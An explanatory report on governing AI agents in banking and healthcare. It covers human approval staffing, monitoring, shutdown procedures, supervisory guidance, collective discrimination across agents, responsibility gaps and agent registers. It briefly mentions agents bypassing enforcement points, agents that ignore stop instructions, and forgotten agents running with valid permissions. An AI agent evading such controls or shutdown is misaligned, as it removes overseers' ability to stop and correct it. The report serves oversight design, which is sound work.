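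A rule that depends on a loan applicant's income works only if someone has written it and the form asks for that income. Agents can also bypass the enforcement point, where the firm checks their actions against its rules, if an older connection to the loan system still works. The firm must decide what happens when the enforcement point fails. Blocking all actions is usually right for payments, but a hospital shouldn't block an urgent warning about a patient because a policy server is offline.

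Trading firms already have to build controls like this. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders. They must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the cap, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

### How many reviewers does human approval need?

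The Morrison Foerster summary distinguishes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Approval takes far more staff time than monitoring.

Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day, the enforcement point escalates 5% of them, and each takes four minutes to review:

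```
10,000 × 0.05         = 500 reviews a day
500 × 4 minutes       = 2,000 minutes, or 33.3 hours
33.3 hours / 8 hours  = 4.2 reviewers with no breaks
33.3 hours / 6 hours  = 5.6 reviewers with breaks and other work
```

The bank therefore needs six reviewers on duty. If the agents work seven days a week and the reviewers five, the bank needs to employ nine, before allowing for holidays and sickness. These figures also depend on requests arriving evenly. If half of them arrive between 9:00 and 11:00, the bank needs nine reviewers on duty during those two hours, or applicants will have to wait.

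The number of reviewers on duty, at six hours of reviewing each, changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Share of actions escalated | 1 minute each | 4 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 20% | 6 | 23 | 56 |

A supervisor can also run this calculation in reverse. If the bank has one reviewer for 500 requests a day, that person has 43 seconds for each, which isn't enough time to open a payslip, compare it with the application and think about any differences.

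### Reviewers who approve by habit

Even when a firm has enough reviewers, they may put too much trust in an agent that has performed reliably before. Singapore's digital ministry calls this automation bias (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists could check the suggestion against the image, whereas a loan officer may see only a figure labelled "verified".

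Rare errors are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Approving a loan is a different task, but the result suggests that a bank that sends its reviewers many harmless actions to be safe may make them less attentive.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the approval rate doesn't prove the users were careless. A bank can measure carelessness better by adding known mistakes to the agent work its staff review, as airports do with fake weapons in luggage scans. For example, it could add ten misread payslips a day and record how many they catch.

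Good reviewers can't compensate for a poor escalation rule. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily actions are wrong, the rule escalates 50 of those, and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes they see. They would stop 40 mistakes. Perfect reviewers would stop only 50, because the other 50 never reach them. The bank would gain more from a better rule, and from showing reviewers the payslip before they see the agent's answer.

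### Monitoring after approval

A firm uses monitoring to find mistakes that nobody escalated. Monitoring draws on logs, complaints and samples of finished work to produce error rates and alerts. An average error rate can hide a serious fault. If 5% of applicants are paid every two weeks and the supplier's agent misreads all their payslips but no others, it is still right for 95% of applicants. The Morrison Foerster summary mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

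Random checks would find this fault quickly. If a share p of payslips is wrong and the bank checks n of them, its chance of finding at least one mistake is:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If a fault affects 5% of payslips, checking 59 at random gives the bank a 95% chance of finding at least one affected payslip. If the fault affects one payslip in a thousand, the bank has to check about 3,000 for the same chance, so it would do better to choose unusual payslips deliberately.

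Checking a credit model against borrowers' later repayments can't show that the bank was wrong to refuse someone, because refused applicants have no repayments to check. The bank has to check the refusals themselves.

### Shutdown and retirement

A shutdown procedure needs a trigger, a person with the authority to act, and a way to stop the agent that works even if it doesn't follow instructions. Revoking the agent's credentials and blocking it at the enforcement point is safer than sending it an instruction to stop. The procedure also needs to be fast, because agents that take 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day would take about 208 more during a ten-minute disagreement over who may stop them.

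Stopping an agent can leave a task half done. For example, a bank may have approved a loan but not sent the money, or sent the money but not recorded it. The DFSA paper treats completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. Managers may also hesitate to stop the agents if they have no other way to do the work. If the agents handle 200 applications a day and staff can handle 40, each day of shutdown adds 160 to the backlog. A bank should therefore practise working without its agents.

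The EU's algorithmic trading rules require trading firms to have a shutdown control that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The rules don't cover an agent that refuses loans.

Retiring an agent is a slower version of the same process. The firm withdraws the agent's credentials, cancels its scheduled jobs, tells the owners of any process that uses its output, and keeps its logs. If the firm skips the first two steps, a forgotten agent may keep running with valid permissions.

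### Managing agents in hospitals

Hospitals buy software from many suppliers and for many departments, so they can end up with duplicate agents and no clear owner for them. Unified Agent Lifecycle Management, a proposal published in January 2026, would give a hospital one system for managing all its agents. It has a register of identities, a layer that coordinates agents across departments, limits on the patient data each agent can use and remember, checks while agents work, and a retirement process that revokes their credentials. The proposal draws on existing standards and research, and doesn't include measured results from a hospital using it.

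The best measurements come from older software. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records systems, sells a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all patients. At 24 US hospitals in another study, the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts in April 2020 because the change in its patients had made the alerts unreliable.

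The model issues warnings but takes no other action, so these results don't show how well the controls would work on agents. But they are a good reason to test a supplier's product on the hospital's own patients and to have a committee that can turn it off. They also show that a tool can get worse even if nobody changes its code. A hospital should therefore require a new review of a tool in its inventory when the hospital's patients change, as well as when the software does.

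### What US bank regulators left out

Model risk management is the work of listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models a bank relies on. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, covers inventories, clear responsibilities, testing, monitoring and suppliers' models. It should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

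SR 26-2 excludes simple fixed rules as well as agentic AI, so it may not cover any part of the decision to refuse the loan. The supplier's agent is agentic AI, and the bank's minimum income of 35,000 is a fixed rule. If the credit agent used a statistical credit score, the guidance would apply to the scoring model but not to the agent that acted on the score.

The exclusion changes less than it seems to, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Banks must still obey the law, including the duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Supervisors can also act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank could still sensibly apply the advice on suppliers' models to suppliers' agents, by testing them before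 use and comparing their output with real outcomes.

In April, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future" in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and apparently hadn't appeared by early December. But the agencies have proposed new guidance on suppliers, and on 13 November they gave the public more time to comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

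The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Its sixteen components include human oversight, testing, resilience and auditability. But it sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, since its examiner may use it during the next inspection.

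State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI inspections, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### What other supervisors ask for

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI, which the government has since revised, is the closest to a practical guide. The MDDI announcement describes four parts: limiting agents' autonomy and access in advance, requiring human approval at set points, applying technical controls such as testing and lists of permitted services, and training users. The framework applies to organisations in general, not just financial firms.

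The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial firms, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would cover agents and ask firms to keep an inventory of their uses of AI, assess how much each one matters, and control it from development to retirement. Firms would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issued the final version.

In *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, Britain's FCA gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists three subjects: consumer protection, governance and operational resilience. In November the FCA added that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). Albu reports that firms should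 also prepare for customers' own agents by working out how to recognise one, what it may do and what the customer has consented to.

Most of these documents are not binding:

| Document | Main request | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | List, test and monitor traditional models | No, and it excludes agents |
| OCC framework | None for banks, as it guides examiners | No |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Limit agents and set points for human approval | No |
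| MAS guidelines | Keep an inventory and match controls to risk | Not law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when assessing it |
| FCA examples | Apply existing duties to AI | The examples aren't, but the duties are |
| Dubai paper | None, as it is published for research and discussion | No |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Limit orders and be able to cancel them all | Yes |

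### Should supervisors write detailed rules now?

The case for waiting is that detailed rules could soon be out of date. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, but that banks still have to govern it. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also favours outcome-focused rules over new rules for AI. A badly chosen rule could be very expensive. If a supervisor required human approval for every action, the bank with 10,000 actions a day would need 112 reviewers instead of six, and most of them would be approving harmless requests.

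But banks can't easily plan for expectations they have to guess. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) complained that supervisors applied the existing guidance inconsistently. It thought the guidance's principles should apply to AI and asked for clarification, but six months later the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. Meanwhile, supervisors have been asking about AI in routine examinations since at least June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank may therefore learn what its supervisor wants only after it has built its system.

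Members of the British trade body TheCityUK disagree about new guidance. Some want non-binding examples for particular situations, while others want any new guidance to address a clearly proven problem (TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*). According to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), US state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

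Supervisors could require firms to name an owner for every agent, keep an inventory and prove that they can stop an agent. These duties would probably still apply after several generations of models. Escalation rates and testing methods would probably need to change sooner, so supervisors could leave those to examples they update often. The EU's trading rules take roughly this approach, since they require a firm to be able to cancel its orders but let it design the mechanism. A supervisor with little technical knowledge could also test a bank's control of its lending agents by asking it to switch one off during an inspection and explain what happened to the unfinished applications.

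## When each agent complies and the combined result does not

Firms usually check their agents one at a time. But some rules apply to the combined result of many decisions, such as how many people a bank approves from each group. A bank can break such a rule even if every agent passes its tests. The same can happen across an industry when many well-run firms rent agents from one supplier.

### Equal scores, unequal approvals

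Three researchers at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, construct a lending example. The bank's agents assess two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. People in the second group have "thin files", or short credit histories, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain. Each agent marks applicants down for that uncertainty:

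```
score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty
approve if score ≥ threshold
```

The bank checks whether each agent gives the same decision to applicants with the same score. Every agent passes every time.

Now take a standard normal distribution of creditworthiness in both groups (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a threshold of 0, and markdowns of 0.2 and 0.6. Ignoring random errors in the estimates, an applicant in the first group needs a creditworthiness of at least 0.2, and one in the second needs 0.6. If Φ(x) is the share of people below x, the approval rates are:

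```
first group:   1 − Φ(0.2) = 0.42
second group:  1 − Φ(0.6) = 0.27
```

The bank would approve half of each group without the markdowns, but with them the second group's approval rate is 65% of the first's, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb.

Young people and recent immigrants often have a short credit history, though that isn't itself a protected characteristic. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the country and on who the applicants are. In November 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop treating unintended effects as discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so an American bank should check which rule is in force.

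The counterexample is correct, but it doesn't require multiple agents. A single agent with these markdowns would produce the same gap, and the bank could find it by comparing that agent's approval rates for the two groups.

Each agent in a chain can also pass this better check while the chain as a whole fails it. Suppose an application must get through four agents in turn, and each agent approves 90% of the first group and 80% of the second among the applicants who reach it. Each agent's ratio is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, which is above four-fifths. But after four agents, 66% of the first group and 41% of the second remain, a ratio of 0.62. Detecting this requires comparing the applicants who enter the chain with those who remain at the end.

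### Six types of failure

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues sort such failures into six types. The examples in this table mostly come from cases discussed earlier:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Acceptable decisions add up to an unacceptable total | The approval gap above |
| Interaction | Agents adapt to one another's behaviour | A hospital's agent learns to request only the nine days that an insurer's agent approves at once |
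| Shared environment | Agents react to the same signal without communicating | Many lenders' agents tighten their limits after the same bad news |
| Shared information | An error or a secret spreads through messages or memory | The credit agent relies on the misread income |
| Permissions | Valid permissions combine into an action nobody authorised | Three repair agents each approve 2,000 on a claim capped at 5,000 |
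| Accountability | Nobody can explain or answer for the joint result | The bank, its supplier and the model's developer blame one another |

The types overlap, but they need different remedies. A shared budget would fix the insurance claim and do nothing about the approval gap.

### The two simulations

The first simulation follows 200 lending agents over 400 steps and is repeated 20 times with different random numbers. Both groups again have the same true creditworthiness, but the estimates are about twice as noisy for people with thin files (0.65 against 0.30). The agents share a signal about losses on the bank's loans, which makes them more cautious over time. The limit on the gap in approval rates is 5 percentage points.

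When only the individual agents were checked, the gap grew from 5 to 41 points, although no agent failed its check. In a second version, a controller measured the gap directly. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the controller reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and corrected the rest in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

Both results follow closely from the simulation's design. The agents' caution rises by about 0.012 a step because the simulation is programmed that way, and the controller receives the exact gap without delay. A real bank often doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to. The simulation also leaves out any bad loans or delays that the correction would cause for the bank.

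The second simulation tests a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour before any rule is broken. Agents choose among eight types of action, one of them prohibited. In half of the 200 runs, their behaviour drifts. For the first 70 steps they only change how often they choose the permitted actions, and after that they choose the prohibited one increasingly often. A violation occurs when the prohibited action exceeds 10% of decisions.

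The monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps, compared with 12 for a simpler monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers set both to raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs. But they had built a 70-step warning period into the drift, and the simpler monitor was designed not to track that period. If agents went straight to the prohibited action, the first monitor's advantage might disappear.

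None of the simulated agents used a language model. The simulations illustrate parts of ARIA, the researchers' proposed architecture for governing groups of agents. It combines written policies, monitoring of combined results, limits on authority, ways to contain problems, a process for revising the policies, and training to keep human reviewers competent. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested ARIA in a working bank and that their paper isn't evidence that Santander uses it. They propose field trials in five stages, with outside academics who are free to publish unfavorable results, because a bank that evaluates its own system has a reason to find that it works.

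### How the monitor works

The monitor, called M₂, compares the observed mix of decisions with the mix the bank expects. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let O(x) and E(x) be the observed and expected shares of decisions of type x:

```
A(x) = (O(x) + E(x)) / 2
JS   = ½ Σ O(x) log(O(x)/A(x)) + ½ Σ E(x) log(E(x)/A(x))
M₂   = 1 − JS / log 2
```

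M₂ is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the bank expects to approve 60% of applications and approves 70%, the averages are 65% and 35%, JS is about 0.0055, and M₂ is about 0.992. Larger changes also move it surprisingly little:

| Approvals observed, with 60% expected | M₂ |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.000 |
| 65% | 0.998 |
| 70% | 0.992 |
| 80% | 0.965 |
| 90% | 0.909 |
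| 100% | 0.764 |

The bank could be approving a third more people than it planned to while the dashboard shows 0.965, which a manager may take as normal. The indicator's usefulness therefore depends on its alarm threshold. An alarm set at 0.95 would miss the change to 80%. If each check covers 400 decisions, an alarm set at 0.998 would catch a real change to 70% about 98% of the time, and chance alone would set it off in about 4% of checks. For a daily check, that is roughly one false alarm every five working weeks, which a bank could tolerate. With fewer decisions per check, the same threshold would produce many more false alarms.

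M₂ also depends on which categories the bank counts. Suppose two groups of equal size each have an approval rate of 60%, and the rates then move to 75% and 45%. The overall rate is still 60%, so an M₂ based on total approvals stays at 1. The bank has to calculate M₂ separately for each group to detect the change.

An error that was present when the bank set its expectations counts as normal. If the supplier's agent was already misreading two-weekly payslips, the extra refusals are part of the expected 40%. M₂ can also fall for harmless reasons, such as an advertising campaign that attracts richer applicants.

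Banks already use simpler statistics to detect such changes, including the population stability index. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list it among the methods M₂ should have to beat in a field trial. Until someone runs that comparison, a bank has little reason to switch to M₂, but it could apply the statistic it already uses to its agents' combined output.

### Is somebody always responsible?

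When a combined result is bad, the bank also needs to know who could have prevented it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines responsibility narrowly. A person or AI agent is responsible for a bad outcome if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no person or agent is responsible in this sense.

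One of their examples is clemency in US states where a board and the governor must both agree to spare a condemned prisoner. Suppose the board says no and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent. The board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the governor might still have refused. The governor had no power to overrule the board, so neither is responsible. A bank creates the same gap in responsibility if it requires both a fraud agent and a credit agent to approve a loan, and the fraud agent wrongly refuses first.

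Changing the order of decisions sometimes closes a gap, though no order does so in the clemency case. In another example, a salsa team of one woman and two men needs the woman and at least one man to wear the same colour. If all three choose independently and arrive in different colours, none of them could have ensured a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always copy one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man could have matched her, and each can blame the other.

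Checking a whole procedure for gaps means determining whether, for every way it can go wrong, some participant had an action that would have prevented the failure whatever later participants did. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π₃-complete when a compact logical formula describes the procedure. This means it is among the hardest problems with the same three-layered form (every failure, some action, all later actions). No fast method can solve every case unless P equals NP, which few experts expect. Going from four yes-or-no agents to 40 raises the number of possible combinations of answers from 16 to about 1.1 trillion.

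De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that governance can't rely on exhaustive checking alone. That is reasonable for large networks, but the theorem concerns the worst case. A bank can list all 16 combinations for a four-agent loan process in an afternoon. In practice, the bigger obstacle is that nobody can write a complete formula for what agents based on language models might do.

A bank can also design a process without responsibility gaps. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that, when participants know all earlier actions, the procedures without gaps are exactly the "elected dictatorships", where at some point on every path one participant can secure either outcome. A loan officer who can overrule both agents has that power, but lacks the knowledge to use it well if the officer sees only a figure labelled "verified". The result for imperfect information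 is less simple.

A gap in this sense doesn't release the bank from its legal duties. The definition can also assign responsibility to the wrong party. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time hit him from behind. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver isn't, because the uncle would have avoided the crash by driving on, but few courts would agree.

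### Many firms, one model

Imagine three banks that rent payslip readers from three suppliers. Each reader misreads 5% of payslips. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one in 8,000 people who apply to all three banks will have a payslip misread at every one. If the three suppliers use the same underlying model and it always fails on the same payslips, the figure is one in 20. Each bank's own tests show a 5% error rate in both cases. But in the second case, an applicant whose payslip is misread at one bank will also have it misread at the other two, and may reasonably conclude that three independent lenders can't all be wrong.

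A bank may not know that it shares a model with its competitors. The DFSA paper warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. It adds that steps taken to protect individual firms can together make a disruption worse. For instance, if a shared model fails and every bank switches to the same backup, the backup may fail too. No single firm or country can fully assess either risk.

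The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes chips as the most concentrated. Models whose weights anyone can download make a bank less dependent on a particular company, because the bank can run them on its own computers. But if every bank downloads the same model, they still share its errors.

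### Agents that react to the same signal

Financial supervisors worry most about shared models in markets, where many agents might sell at once. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. If too many withdraw, the fund fails and those who stayed may get nothing.

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Withdrawing always paid a little, while staying occasionally paid nothing, and each time that happened the investors lowered their estimate of staying's value. Investors that used a language model never withdrew from a strong fund. But when the fund's condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions made different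 choices because they predicted the others' behavior differently. Giving each one slightly different private information made their choices more similar.

So firms that use the same model may not all act alike. The FSB suggests counting how many firms use each widely used model as a sign of correlated behaviour, but the simulation shows that this count could overstate or understate the correlation. Language models also do not necessarily follow the crowd more than people do. In laboratory versions of classic trading experiments, they relied mostly on their own information, although instructions to maximise profit could make them follow the crowd. These results all come from simple games, so they show what could happen in a market but not how likely it is.

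Official bodies have been cautious about the size of the risk. In its 2025 report, the FSB found little empirical evidence that correlations caused by AI affect markets. But it had no direct way to measure them, and few of the authorities it surveyed collected data on the subject, so the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring.

A British parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen, and called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, rejected the accusation in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, saying that financial firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which regulators can oversee directly. At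 that point the government had not designated any.

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify market swings, and that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". One idea in the speech is a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a crash. Stock exchanges already do something similar when they halt trading after large falls. But a halt would also stop investors who have good reasons to sell.

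The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are now running their own experiments. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents based on language models manage simulated investment portfolios so that researchers can study what makes the agents behave alike and what might prevent it. The project had published no results by June.

The FSB's main advice so far is for individual firms. In June it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, and Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the final version in October contained twelve practices. According to Orrick (2026), the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard or design it for the risks of the most advanced models. Good practice at each firm helps, but three banks could all follow it fully and still reject the same applicant for the same wrong reason.

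### Identifiers and registers

Several proposals would give firms and supervisors a shared way to identify agents and the services behind them:

| Proposal | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier that an agent shows to every firm it deals with | Link an agent's actions, and those of its sub-agents, across firms | Also links its user's private dealings |
| A public register of agents | Show who answers for an agent | Goes out of date quickly |
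| A supervisor's register of critical AI services | Show which firms depend on the same supplier | Costly to compile, and firms may not know their suppliers' suppliers |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for agent identifiers because an agent could split a harmful job among sub-agents so that each part looks innocent, and an identifier could connect the parts. An ordinary OAuth token can't connect them across firms, and nested `act` fields can do so only if every firm cooperates. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers a delegation from start to finish.

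Proposals for registers borrow from company law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered version proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, and gives deployers some legal protection in return. That incentive matters because careless operators are the least likely to register voluntarily. But the protection must not be so generous that an injured customer has nobody to sue.

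Banks have a practical interest too. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reports that the president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, warned that checking agents will become a compliance task like checking customers. But an identifier helps only with agents that show it, so Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, also recommends limiting agents' actions with spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything unusual, and a way to undo what an agent has done.

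The strongest objection is privacy. If a customer's assistant shows the same identifier to a bank, a pharmacy and a divorce lawyer, the three could combine their records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also notes that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Showing each firm a different identifier would prevent the firms from combining records, as long as only the issuer could link the identifiers and did so only under a legal order. But the issuer would then hold a very sensitive list of which identifiers belong to the same customer.

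The cost of a register depends on how much it covers. A bank with 50 agents that change every two weeks would file 1,300 updates a year, and listing every short-lived sub-agent would be impractical. It would be cheaper to register the firms that operate agents and require them to keep the details themselves.

Whoever runs a register that banks rely on can decide which agents may do business. Large banks already block outside agents that might move customers' deposits elsewhere, so they could use a register under their control to exclude competitors less openly. Breeden also worries that AI companies and payment systems will each build their own protocols and keep their customers within them. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares centralised, corporate and distributed designs, expects that they will have to work together, and favours open governance by many parties, as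 with the internet's domain names. Rejected operators would also need a quick, independent appeal. Banks should plan for the register going offline, since otherwise one failure could stop every agent at once.

The supervisor's register of services looks like the best place to start, because it needs no customer data and the EU already has much of it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, and in November 2025 EU supervisors used those registers to designate 19 critical suppliers. Adding the underlying model and its version to each entry would be a modest change. Once one bank had found a mistake in a payslip reader, the supervisor would know which other banks to call, although the register wouldn't reveal the mistake itself.
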